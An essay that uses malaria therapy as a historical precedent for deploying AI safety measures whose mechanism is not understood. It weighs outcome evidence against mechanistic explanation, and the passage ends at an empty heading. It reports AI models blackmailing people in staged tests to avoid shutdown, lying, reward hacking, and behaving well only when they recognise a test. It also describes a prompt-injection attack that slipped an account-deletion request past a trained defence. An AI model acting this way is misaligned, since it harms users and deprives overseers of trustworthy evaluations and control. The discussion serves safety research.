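# Malaria therapy as a precedent for using AI safety measures before their mechanism is understood

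## Malaria therapy and the question it raises for AI safety

Malaria therapy was a treatment for general paresis, a late form of syphilis that attacks the brain. Physicians infected the patient with malaria, allowed a series of high fevers, and then cured the malaria with quinine. The Viennese psychiatrist Julius Wagner-Jauregg introduced the treatment in 1917 and won the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for it in 1927. By then hospitals across Europe and beyond had adopted it, although it killed some patients and nobody could say with confidence why others improved. Penicillin replaced it after the Second World War.

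Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems now face a similar problem. They sometimes find that a training method makes a system behave better in safety tests, but they cannot explain how. They then have to decide whether to use the method, and on what terms.

### General paresis

Physicians also called the disease general paralysis of the insane, or dementia paralytica. It is caused by the syphilis bacterium, a corkscrew-shaped organism (a spirochaete) that in some patients invades the brain, typically more than ten years after infection. Clayton (2025) describes the usual course in *Malaria therapy for neurosyphilis at Mont Park Hospital for the insane*, a study of patient records from an Australian asylum. The first signs were a change in personality and a fine tremor of the tongue. Mania or depression followed, along with mental decline, slurred speech and an unsteady walk.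 About 80% of patients died within four years of the first symptoms. Without treatment, up to 5% recovered completely but temporarily, mostly for weeks or months, and up to 15% recovered partially. These spontaneous remissions make it hard to judge any treatment for the disease.

At its peak, general paresis accounted for a fifth of admissions and a third of deaths in the asylums of western Europe and the United States, according to Fiolet and Daey Ouwens in *History of Neurology*. Most of the patients were men between their early thirties and mid-forties, many of them with young children. Wernstedt (1927), in the *Award ceremony speech* for Wagner-Jauregg's Nobel Prize, said that patients died so regularly that physicians used death to settle doubtful diagnoses, and took recovery as a sign that the patient had probably had some other disease.

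Many physicians long thought general paresis was hereditary. Hutton's *Recent Advances in the Aetiology and Treatment of Neurosyphilis* lists the discoveries that changed their minds. Schaudinn and Hoffmann identified the spirochaete in 1905, Plaut applied the Wassermann reaction (a laboratory test for syphilis) to spinal fluid in 1908, and Noguchi demonstrated spirochaetes in the brains of people with general paresis in 1913. These discoveries did not produce a cure, and mercury and arsenic compounds, which had some success against early syphilis, did little once the disease had progressed to general paresis.

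### From fever to malaria

Wagner-Jauregg (1857–1940) trained in experimental pathology in Vienna before taking a post at a psychiatric clinic there in 1883 with almost no experience of psychiatry, according to the Nobel Foundation's biography, *Julius Wagner-Jauregg*. Doctors had noticed since antiquity that mentally ill patients sometimes improved after a fever, and he noticed it in his own patients. In an 1887 paper he collected the published reports and his own cases, and concluded that fever could cure psychosis. He also discussed whether a doctor could justifiably infect patients to cause a fever.

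According to Gartlehner and Stepper (2011), writing for the James Lind Library, he first tested the idea with streptococci taken from people with erysipelas, a skin infection, and saw no useful effect. After moving to Graz in 1889, he dropped the fever work and studied goitre, which led to the sale of iodised salt in the affected parts of Austria. Back in Vienna from 1893, he returned to fever with tuberculin, a preparation that Robert Koch had introduced in 1890. During these experiments he noticed, more or less by chance, that some patients with general paresis improved, and his theory about psychosis in general became a treatment for that one disease.

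In 1900 and 1901 Wagner-Jauregg and his assistant Alexander Pilcz put tuberculin to a fairly rigorous test. They gave it to 69 patients with general paresis and left 69 others untreated, assigning patients to the two groups in turn. This method, called alternation, was a forerunner of randomisation, and it makes it harder for a doctor to steer healthier patients towards the treatment. More of the treated patients went into remission. When Wagner-Jauregg presented the results at a congress in Budapest in 1909, his audience was sceptical.

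Wagner-Jauregg turned to malaria on 14 June 1917, when a soldier had just arrived at the clinic with fevers that followed the pattern of tertian malaria. *Benefits and risks of psychiatric actions and the patient's right of self-determination* quotes him as saying that the idea of injecting the soldier's blood into patients with general paresis struck him like lightning. He had already suggested malaria as a source of fever thirty years earlier, as Natarajan (2022) points out in *Malariotherapy*. He inoculated ten patients that year, nine of whom caught malaria, and published the cases in 1918. Some further patients then received blood that carried the far more dangerous tropical form of malaria. Several of them died, and he suspended the work for a time.

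### The procedure

The details varied between hospitals. Clayton reconstructs the routine of Reginald Ellery, the psychiatrist who ran the malaria clinic at Mont Park, near Melbourne, in 1927 and 1928. The best measurements come from patients whom the General Hospital in Vienna infected between 1951 and 1969. Wolff, Kainz and colleagues (2025) analysed their files in *Clinical and Parasitological Characteristics of Plasmodium vivax Malaria in Malaria-Naïve Patients*.

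The physician first drew blood from someone in the middle of a malarial fever who had not yet taken any antimalarial drug. He wanted *Plasmodium vivax*, which causes "benign tertian" malaria, because it brings high fevers but kills far less often than the tropical parasite, *Plasmodium falciparum*. Once a hospital had one infected patient, it could use that patient's blood to infect the next. *Fast and fierce versus slow and smooth*, an article on deliberate malaria infection, reports that Wagner-Jauregg claimed to have kept a single strain going through two hundred such transfers. If the chain broke, the hospital had to get infected blood from elsewhere. Mont Park got its blood from New South Wales in November 1927, by train, in a thermos on ice.

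Ellery then injected the blood into the muscle between the shoulder blades. The Vienna doctors of the 1950s and 1960s mostly used a vein, and gave 4 to 8 millilitres. Their patients with neurosyphilis (syphilis of the nervous system, whose most severe form is general paresis) had their first fever after about eight days and their second about 41 hours later, after which the gaps shortened. Temperatures peaked at around 40°C. These patients had six fevers on average. Ellery aimed for twelve, each above 104°F (40°C), with intensive nursing and a diet of liver in between.

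Quinine then ended the malaria. It could do so reliably because patients had been infected through injected blood. Wolff and colleagues explain that natural infection can leave dormant parasites in the liver that later cause relapses. Injected blood carries only the forms that live in red blood cells, so a drug that kills those forms cures the patient outright.

Finally, patients received a drug against the syphilis itself. Doctors in Vienna used neosalvarsan, an arsenic compound, and those at Mont Park gave weekly injections of another, tryparsamide, for about sixteen weeks. By the end, a patient had been through an infection, a series of fevers, two drugs and several weeks of unusually attentive care, so doctors could not tell from a recovery which of these had helped.

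### Worldwide use, the Nobel Prize and penicillin

Other countries quickly followed. Hektoen International, a medical humanities journal, dates adoption to 1920 in Germany, 1922 in Britain, Italy and Czechoslovakia, and 1923 in the United States, the Soviet Union, France and Denmark. Within ten years of the first report, malaria therapy was the standard treatment. William White, who directed St Elizabeths Hospital in Washington, gave a reason that many of his colleagues probably shared. In remarks that the *Otago Daily Times* printed in *The Malaria Cure* (1928), he said that patients with this disease practically always died and that "anything that gives a ray of hope is worth trying."

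The Swedish psychiatrist Bror Gadelius, a member of the Nobel committee, refused to support a prize for a doctor who gave malaria to patients already suffering from general paresis, and called such a doctor a criminal. The committee eventually awarded the prize in 1927. The official citation, reproduced on the Nobel Foundation's summary page, *Julius Wagner-Jauregg*, honours the discovery of "the therapeutic value of malaria inoculation" and does not mention why the treatment worked.

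Hospitals treated tens of thousands of patients with malaria before penicillin, which kills the spirochaete directly, became generally available in the mid-1940s. Most then stopped using malaria within a few years, but Vienna continued until the late 1960s, often combining it with penicillin. The General Hospital there infected 869 people between 1951 and 1969, 158 of whom had a main diagnosis of schizophrenia. Wolff and colleagues suggest that Vienna continued partly because of loyalty to Wagner-Jauregg's legacy and because it still had a supply of the parasite when other cities had lost theirs.

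Wagner-Jauregg retired in 1928. From that year until 1934 he headed an Austrian eugenics league, according to *Austrian neurologists under the swastika* (Martin, Fangerau and Karenberg, 2020). He advocated the forced sterilisation of people who were mentally ill, criminal or, in his view, genetically inferior. He supported Nazism and applied to join the Nazi Party a few months before his death in 1940. Gartlehner and Stepper report that the party rejected him because his first wife was Jewish.

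### What physicians knew in 1927

Physicians in 1927 knew what caused general paresis, how to produce the fevers and, given the right parasite, how to stop them. They did not know how a bout of malaria could leave a patient able to go back to work. People often say that the treatment worked and nobody knew why, which overstates how little was understood.

Some physicians guessed at how malaria therapy worked. White thought that high temperatures injured the spirochaete. Wagner-Jauregg told his students that malaria seemed to heal ulcers in the brain, according to TIME magazine's report on the prize. Wernstedt, praising the treatment before the King of Sweden, gave the history of the idea and the recovery figures but no theory. Natarajan, writing 95 years later, judges that the mechanism is still unclear, as is the reason tertian malaria helped when the tropical form did not.

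The mechanism of a treatment is the chain of causes by which it produces its effect. Outcome evidence is evidence that a treatment changes results, whether or not anyone can explain how. In 1931 Wagner-Jauregg reported a comparison between malaria and Saprovitan, a rival preparation for inducing fever, in which he had again assigned patients alternately to the two treatments. None of the ten patients given Saprovitan went into remission. He could conclude that malaria was the better choice without a theory of fever.

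Outcome evidence can also be weak, such as a recovery rate reported without a comparison group. Knowing a treatment's mechanism does not guarantee a benefit either, since the treatment can kill bacteria as predicted and still harm the patient more than it helps. Knowing the mechanism mainly helps predict what will happen in untried cases, such as a different strain, a weaker patient or another disease.

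### Training and testing an AI system

The AI systems at issue are mostly language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Given some text, a language model computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. It writes whole answers by repeatedly choosing a continuation, and if developers connect it to other software, it can also run programs or send email. The model computes these probabilities with a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations that depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights automatically. In the first and largest stage, a procedure runs through an enormous amount of text, compares the model's predictions with the words that actually come next, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

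The resulting model is good at continuing text of any kind, including text that no company would want its product to write, so developers train it further. In fine-tuning, they apply much the same procedure to a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as several thousand questions with careful answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and a person, a second model or an automatic check scores its attempts. The procedure then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers choose the scoring system without choosing how the model learns to score well. If an automatic check for computer code has a loophole, training may reinforce exploiting the loophole instead of writing working code, which researchers call reward hacking.

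A safety measure in training is a change that a developer makes to the examples, the scoring or the accompanying instructions to reduce harmful behaviour in the finished model. For example, a developer might add examples in which the model declines to help with a weapon. Such measures take money and computing time, and they can make a model less useful. Heavy training in refusal, for instance, can lead a model to refuse harmless requests too. Researchers call these losses the alignment tax or, less often, the safety tax.

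To test a measure, a developer can train two copies of the same model, one with the measure and one without, then give both the same prompts and count the bad responses. Suppose the copy without the measure gives deceptive answers in 80 of 1,000 test conversations and the copy with it does so in 5 (these numbers are invented). That would be good evidence about outcomes. In one way it would be better than any evidence Wagner-Jauregg could have collected, because the copies were identical before the measure, unlike any two patients. Developers also employ testers who try to provoke bad behaviour. They publish many of their test results in a system card, a document on a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

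The count does not show why deceptive answers fell from 80 to 5 in 1,000. A developer can inspect every weight, but the weights are not labelled, and any one behaviour depends on a great many of them. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks, can trace some of these computations but not yet most of them. Different internal changes would also produce the same 5 in 1,000. The training may have reduced deception in general, or only on the subjects in the test. Or the model may now answer honestly when a prompt looks like a test and deceptively elsewhere. The model would get the same test score in each case but behave differently in public use.

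A developer in this position resembles a hospital director of the mid-1920s in some ways. The developer may know what caused the unwanted behaviour, as physicians knew that syphilis caused their patients' illness. The developer may also be able to withdraw the model if things go wrong, as physicians could stop the malaria with quinine, though nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Neither can explain how the measure leads to the improvement. How far the likeness extends beyond that is open to dispute, partly because the hospital director's patients were dying.

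What should developers do with a safety measure that has known costs, good test results and no settled explanation? One view is that they should adopt it based on those results, because people may come to harm while researchers look for the mechanism. Another is that they should wait until someone can explain it, because without an explanation nobody can tell where it will fail. A middle view is that they may use it provisionally if they disclose its risks, track what happens and decide in advance what would make them stop.

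## The case for acting on results before there is an explanation

A good deal of medical history supports adopting an unexplained safety measure based on its test results. Doctors relied on some of their most useful drugs for decades without knowing how they worked. They also harmed patients with treatments that had a convincing explanation.

### Drugs that came before their explanations

Chemists at Bayer made aspirin in 1897, and doctors prescribed it for most of the twentieth century without knowing how it worked. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. In 1995 researchers published a detailed picture of how it disables the enzyme that makes them. The explanation came 74 or 98 years after the drug, depending on how much detail an explanation needs.

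The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that lithium calmed patients with mania. He got the idea from a theory about toxic substances in the body that psychiatrists have since abandoned. Seventy-seven years later, lithium is still a standard treatment for bipolar disorder, and nobody is sure why it steadies mood.

General anaesthesia is older than either. William Morton, a dentist, demonstrated ether to surgeons in Boston in 1846. In 2011, the philosopher Jeremy Howick wrote in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* that the mechanism of general anaesthesia was still not well understood.

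Howick also describes what happened when doctors waited for a mechanism. In a Vienna maternity clinic in the 1840s, Ignaz Semmelweis found that fewer mothers died of childbed fever when doctors disinfected their hands. His colleagues rejected the finding, arguably because they had no germ theory to explain it. A century later, many people doubted the studies linking smoking to lung cancer until researchers established how smoke causes tumours. The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson had cited both episodes to argue that establishing a cause in medicine requires a mechanism as well as outcome evidence. Howick draws the opposite lesson, because mothers and smokers kept dying before the mechanisms were known.

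But a list of successes proves less than it seems to, because it leaves out the many unexplained remedies that did nothing. Aspirin differs from those remedies because it does better than a placebo when the two are compared, so the case for acting on results depends heavily on how good such comparisons are.

### Why evidence-based medicine ranks outcomes above mechanisms

The evidence-based medicine movement took its name and programme from a group of doctors at McMaster University in Canada. In 1992 they asked physicians to put less weight on intuition, unsystematic experience and reasoning from how a disease works, and more on clinical research. Howick gives the clearest account of why the movement rated reasoning from mechanisms so low.

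Such reasoning is a chain of inferences from the treatment, through what it does in the body, to an outcome the patient cares about, such as living longer. The chain can fail because the body contains more mechanisms than anyone has listed, and a drug may trigger one that the account leaves out. It can also fail when the account is correct, because the same mechanism does not always respond in the same way. Howick cites a count of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition doctors prescribe them for.

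The best-known failure involves two heart drugs, encainide and flecainide. Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those who have them are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs suppress the extra beats, so they seemed likely to prevent sudden deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did.

The investigators first tried drugs on each patient until they found one that suppressed the extra beats. This worked for 75% of the 2,309 people recruited by March 1989, and only those patients were randomly assigned to receive the drug or a placebo. *Preliminary report* (1989) found that after an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. In the final count, reported in Journal Watch's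 *Final report CAST study* (1991), 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

The parts of the explanation that doctors could check had held up. The extra beats did go with a higher risk of death, and the drugs did suppress them in these patients. In the abstract of their final report, which appears in the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the investigators wrote that the mechanisms behind the excess deaths "remain unknown." But they still advised against the drugs for such patients, based only on patient outcomes. Howick repeats an estimate that drugs of this kind killed more people every year than died in action in the entire Vietnam War.

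CAST is an awkward example for AI developers to cite, however, because the suppression of extra heartbeats was itself an excellent measured result. Doctors had relied on that measure when they should have counted deaths. A score on a safety test may also be closer to an indirect measure, like extra heartbeats, than to a direct measure of harm, like deaths.

A comparison that measures the right outcome can also mislead if it is unfair. In 1987 researchers compared the records of 2,656 women who took oestrogen with those of 3,437 who did not. The women on hormones seemed less likely to die of every cause except cancer. Other studies agreed, there was a plausible mechanism involving blood fats and clotting, and doctors prescribed the hormones widely. In 2002 a large randomised trial suggested the opposite, at least for women over sixty. In the earlier data, women who did not take hormones were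 also more likely to die by homicide, which hormones do not prevent. The two groups had differed before treatment began, which statisticians call selection bias.

Howick accepts reasoning from mechanisms when someone has identified every relevant link and allowed for the ways those links might not behave as expected. Radiotherapy, for example, shrinks large goitres, and a goitre that presses on the windpipe obstructs breathing, so he thinks doctors could have concluded without a trial that radiotherapy would help these patients breathe. A trial confirmed that it did. Few current explanations of a language model's behaviour would meet Howick's standard, so developers have to rely on outcomes.

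### Accuracy and explanation in medical AI

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London applied this reasoning to AI programs that read medical images or predict which patients will die. The most accurate programs are often the hardest to understand, and some critics wanted hospitals to prefer simpler ones that a doctor can inspect, even if those make more mistakes.

London thinks the critics are holding medicine to the standards of structural engineering. An engineer can explain why a bridge will stand because engineering theory covers nearly everything that matters to the bridge. Medical theory is much patchier. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until a series of trials showed that the theory was false. London argues that where theories are that unreliable, a well-tested result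 is better grounded than the theory meant to explain it. He adds that experienced doctors also weigh a patient's age, sex and other illnesses in ways they cannot fully explain. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice." A hospital that chooses a simpler but less accurate program will miss illnesses that the more accurate one would have caught.

The critics' favourite example is a program for predicting deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. They did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved them. But a hospital that used the ratings to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in great danger. London answers that the program correctly predicted who would die under existing care, and that the mistake would be using it to answer a different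 question. He would restrict each program to the exact task it has passed tests on, compare it with ordinary care in clinical trials, and keep auditing it afterwards.

This is a good reply, but it depends on somebody noticing that the program is answering a different question. In this case, researchers noticed because a more readable model, trained on the same records, showed the asthma pattern as an explicit rule. London's remedy is also easier to apply to a program that reads scans than to a chatbot, which people use for tasks that nobody listed in advance.

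### The argument from urgency

Even people who want an explanation may be unable to wait for one. Joseph Earle Moore, a professor of medicine at Johns Hopkins who specialized in syphilis, defended malaria therapy by saying that "desperate situations usually justify desperate risks." Published death rates from the treatment ran from 4% to 20%, far below the death rate from untreated general paresis. A hospital that insisted on knowing the mechanism would have turned patients away until penicillin arrived, when the mechanism was still unknown. If malaria therapy helped at all, which historians now dispute, more patients would have died under that policy.

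Fiolet and Daey Ouwens, who quote Moore, read the remark as a sign of how hopeless physicians and patients felt about the disease. They think this hopelessness made early discussion of the deaths mostly perfunctory. Both readings can be right, because desperation is a reason to act sooner and also makes people worse judges of whether the action worked.

AI developers face pressure to act before they have an explanation because the technology is advancing quickly, at a pace they partly set themselves. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that AI had begun to automate AI research. If capabilities then improve much faster, developers may have little time to work out how to control the resulting systems. A safety measure held back until it is explained could come too late to protect people from a dangerous model already in use.

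### The empirical approach to alignment

Alignment is the work of making an AI system's behaviour match what its developers intend. Some researchers have held that it must be worked out in theory beforehand, because nobody could safely experiment on a system more capable than its makers. Beren Millidge argued against this from intellectual history in *Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022). He wrote that most fields get nowhere without a constant supply of new evidence, and he saw no reason alignment should be different. Theory-first work on alignment turned out to be slow and has fallen out of fashion, according to the essay *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark*.

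Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues more specifically that there are so many possible systems, failures and remedies that a theorist can easily focus on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) applies the same thinking to public use. It argues that AI is improving through a series of gradually stronger systems, so the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

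Some of the support comes from people whose job is to find explanations. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a network's activity into parts that people can interpret. The researchers judged their progress by how accurately the parts reproduced the original activity. The accuracy improved, but they could not tell how much that mattered. They learned more by trying the technique on practical tasks, and it did poorly on several of them. The team now wants researchers to test their ideas on a practical task and to start with the simplest method that might work.

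Leike points out that several models from early 2025 and earlier cheated on programming tests or lied, and that most would blackmail people in staged scenarios to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic responded to the blackmail with a few example answers and reinforcement-learning tasks, and some artificial data for the scoring model. The blackmail rate fell to roughly zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and stayed there in later models. Leike concludes that simple interventions work very well. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, sees a similar trend across several measures in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), but does not think alignment is improving fast enough to match the rising stakes.

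By 2026 AI agents could do this kind of trial and error. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents to work on ten failures in small language models, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). An agent proposed a training method, trained the model with it for about half an hour, received a score, and repeated the process for up to two days. The agents had to write down a rationale for each method, but the winning methods were the ones that scored highest.

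For all ten failures, the top method also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. Experienced researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea each time, although the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. In a separate experiment, an agent spent about 60 hours training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model than itself. The trained model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training.

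In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, gives a reason to trust work of this sort. He thinks much of it resembles ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Conceptual arguments about alignment are harder to check, because people can often do little except think about them.

### What the argument takes for granted

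A developer who acts on results alone assumes that the benefit is real, that it will carry over to the cases that matter, and that the harm has some limit.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of zero is an example of how hard it can be to establish a benefit. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of internal activity that accompanied this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. That figure is rough, because the subtraction removed only part of the recognition and such tampering can have side effects.

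Leike accepts that awareness of tests has some effect but thinks it is small compared with the overall progress. His best evidence comes from the next model, Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic removed a set of training data that had made the model alert to tests, and the finished model was less alert and better behaved. This is a fair answer for Opus 4.5, but the Sonnet episode still counts against relying on scores alone, because the researchers found the 8% by examining the model's internals.

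It is harder to test whether a real benefit carries over, because the cases that matter most may not exist yet. The CAST investigators could say only that their result might or might not apply to other heart patients. AI developers hope that today's measures, or something like them, will work on much more capable systems. Leike admits that researchers are still working "on easy mode," in which they can read and understand what their models produce, and he calls the alignment of superhuman systems an unsolved problem. OpenAI likewise treats lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive. Anthropic warned in 2023 that, until very capable AI exists, a world in which nobody can control it might look like one in which alignment is easy. If so, good results before then do little to show which of those worlds we are in.

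Chen and colleagues found some evidence that benefits carry over, since their methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, the improvement did not generalise when agents worked towards a good score on a single test, only when they worked with several different tests. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

Wagner-Jauregg could usually end the malaria with quinine, and the CAST investigators could stop two drugs within months because they were counting deaths. Harmful side effects that nobody measures can go on for much longer. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. But their samples were so small that they could be confident a loss was real only if a score fell by roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods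 passed, although instruction-following got worse under every one of them, in five cases by between 9.5 and 12 points.

A developer can at least find losses like these with a larger test. It would be much harder to discover that a measure had taught a model to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up, because hiding it would improve the scores the developer uses to decide whether to drop the measure.

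## The case for requiring an explanation first

A good test result shows what a safety measure did to one model, on one set of tests, alongside any other measures the developer had already applied. Developers usually also want to know how the measure will behave in public use, in the next model, or with measures they add later. People who would require an explanation first argue that only knowledge of the mechanism can settle those questions.

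### Intellectual debt

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2022), in *Intellectual Debt*, compares an unexplained answer to a loan, because whoever adopts it gets the benefit immediately and puts off finding out why it works. Drug companies often do this. The leaflet for the wakefulness drug modafinil, for instance, lists its mechanism as unknown. Zittrain accepts this in individual cases, and thinks only a "consummate pedant" would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody could explain it. He worries about relying on many unexplained answers at once, because machine learning produces them in far more fields than drug discovery did.

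Zittrain argues that as drugs with unknown mechanisms multiply, the number of tests needed to find harmful interactions grows exponentially, and in practice doctors find many of these interactions only after the drugs are on sale. The number of combinations grows the same way for safety measures used in training a model. Ten measures form 1,013 combinations of two or more, and twenty form more than a million. A developer can test the finished model with all of its measures in place, which covers the one combination in use. But if that model fails, or if someone wants to add another measure, the developer has no theory for deciding which combinations to suspect.

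Zittrain's example of a joint failure involves two booksellers on Amazon in 2011. One seller kept its price at 99.83% of its rival's, and the rival kept its own at 127.059% of the first seller's. Each rule made commercial sense, but together they raised both prices by about 27% a day, until the cheapest copy of a used book on fly genetics cost more than $1.7 million. The biologist Michael Eisen could work out the two rules from a few days of prices because each was a single multiplication. If the sellers had used neural networks, he might not have learned why the prices were climbing or when they would stop.

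Zittrain would accept unexplained answers in pizza recipes but worry about them in medical predictions, and he doesn't propose banning them. He wants a public "balance sheet" of where people rely on them, and access for outside academics to the data and algorithms behind the widely used ones.

### Whether proof of a cause requires a mechanism

The philosophers of medicine Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed a stricter requirement in 2007, and Howick was responding to them when he discussed handwashing and smoking. Williamson (2019) defends a version of it in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*. He argues that to establish that a treatment causes recovery, researchers normally have to show both that the two are still correlated after allowing for other factors that might explain both, and that some mechanism leads from the treatment to recovery and accounts for the correlation.

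Williamson includes the mechanism because a correlation can arise without causation, through chance, unequal care for the two groups, or an unmeasured common cause. When the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) assessed mobile phones, one large study had linked the heaviest use to certain cancers, and another large study agreed. But the evidence for any mechanism was weak, so the agency considered chance or bias the most likely explanation. It treated a causal link as possible but not established.

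Howick mainly objects that doctors rightly accepted aspirin and anaesthesia long before anyone could explain them. Williamson replies that researchers need to show only that a mechanism exists, which they can do without knowing its details. If enough large, well-run trials agree, and researchers can rule out bias, chance and other non-causal explanations, some mechanism must connect the treatment to the recovery. He adds that trials alone very rarely meet these conditions. The philosopher Donald Gillies would relax the thesis further and accept a merely plausible mechanism. He thinks Richard Doll and Richard Peto had established by 1976 that smoking causes lung cancer, although nobody had yet confirmed how.

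Williamson's reply makes the thesis easier to defend but less useful to someone who wants AI developers to explain their measures. Suppose a developer runs the two-copy comparison described earlier and repeats the training enough times to rule out luck. That comes close to the conditions that medical trials rarely meet. On Williamson's terms, the developer has established that the measure changed the responses without explaining how. However, the result applies only to that model and to prompts like those in the test. The case for a detailed explanation therefore depends on what the developer wants to conclude about other models and prompts.

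### From one population to another

Benoxaprofen worked in trials on patients aged 18 to 65. When doctors began to prescribe it routinely, it killed a significant number of elderly patients. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) argues that doctors should have suspected the danger, because the liver breaks down the drug and frail elderly people have reduced liver function. A larger trial on younger patients would have measured the benefit more precisely without revealing this danger.

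Philosophers call the difficulty of applying a result to a new population the problem of extrapolation. A result carries over only if the causes that produced it also operate in the new population and nothing there cancels their effect. Wagner-Jauregg's results with tertian malaria, for example, did not carry over to patients who received the tropical parasite, and hospitals took a similar risk when they tried malaria therapy for other illnesses. Researchers need to know something about the mechanism to predict which differences will matter.

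Two IARC decisions that Williamson describes show that knowing the mechanism can justify treating two chemicals differently when evidence about outcomes alone would not. D-limonene, a compound found in citrus peel, causes cancer in male rats. The agency had no human studies of it, and declined to conclude that it causes cancer in people, because the harm to rats involves a protein that only male rats have. For benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in soot and tobacco smoke, the agency again had good animal studies and no suitable human ones. But it knew the mechanism in animals in detail and had excellent evidence that the mechanism in humans was similar, so it concluded that the chemical does cause cancer in people.

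The philosopher Daniel Steel noticed that this reasoning can be circular. To know that rats resemble people in the relevant ways, researchers seem to need to know how the chemical acts in people, and if they knew that, they would not need the rats. Steel's solution, as Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, is to compare only the stages at which the two species are likely to differ. For example, aflatoxins, poisons from mould, cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. Researchers found that rats, mice and people all begin to break aflatoxins down similarly, but mice then detoxify them very effectively, while rats and people do not. They concluded that rats were the better guide to people.

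Howick and colleagues object that the comparison relied on human data after all, and that researchers can easily choose the wrong stages to compare. The first objection seems too strong, since tests on human cells in a dish are much easier to get than a trial in which people eat poison. The second is harder to answer, and it is stronger for language models because nobody has fully mapped their stages. Trott thinks many of the difficulties in research on language models are also problems of extrapolation.

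### Models that recognise tests

For an AI developer, the most troublesome extrapolation is from tests to public use, because a model may be able to tell the two apart, an ability called evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured it in 12 models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model a few questions about where a transcript came from and calculated how often it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give a score of 0.5, and 1 would be perfect. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored highest.

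These scores show what models can do when asked. Li and colleagues did not measure whether models notice tests unprompted or change their behaviour as a result, and they had to assume that the models answered honestly. A bigger trial normally reduces error, but if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a bigger set of recognisable tests would only measure more precisely how it behaves in tests.

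Anthropic withheld the full results of three tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because it did not trust them to represent the model's real behaviour. The test scenarios involved blackmail, an attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. According to the system card, quoted by Simon Willison (2025), the model often wrote in all three that it seemed to be in a test, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised the tests when it did not write this. Training can make the problem worse. According to Anthropic's figures, cited by Li and colleagues, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training.

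A developer cannot correct for this by lowering every safety score by the same small amount, because the distortion varies. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to 35 models whose weights are public. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real, and 13.2% when it warned that a grader would assess the answer. Calling the situation hypothetical hardly changed the average, but it raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points. Nayan and colleagues conclude that test scores overstate how safe models are in use, but these figures do not show that, since the models on average complied least when the prompt called the situation real. The figures do show that a few words of framing can change compliance about as much as a safety measure might.

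A measure can also pass its tests for a reason that has little to do with safety. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) discusses models trained to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. One such model rejected more than 90% of attacks on a standard benchmark. Testers then hid a request to delete a user's account, worded as a demonstration for quality testing. The original model refused, but the trained model carried out requests of this kind 78% of the time. Li and Zhao think the training taught it to react to words that often appear in attacks, and these requests contained none of them. If that is right, a developer who knew what the model had learned could have predicted the failure before testers found it. Researchers have found a related pattern, conditional misalignment, in which bad behaviour persists only for prompts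 that resemble the training context.

Results may also fail to carry over from one model to its successors, which differ in size, training and ability. Developers often learn of such changes from incidents. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from poor alignment from "very low" to "low", which it attributes to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. A good theory of how the models worked might have given some warning. Zittrain argues more generally that having a theory, rather than only answers, lets people notice when the theory stops fitting.

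### Who wants explanations, and what interpretability can provide

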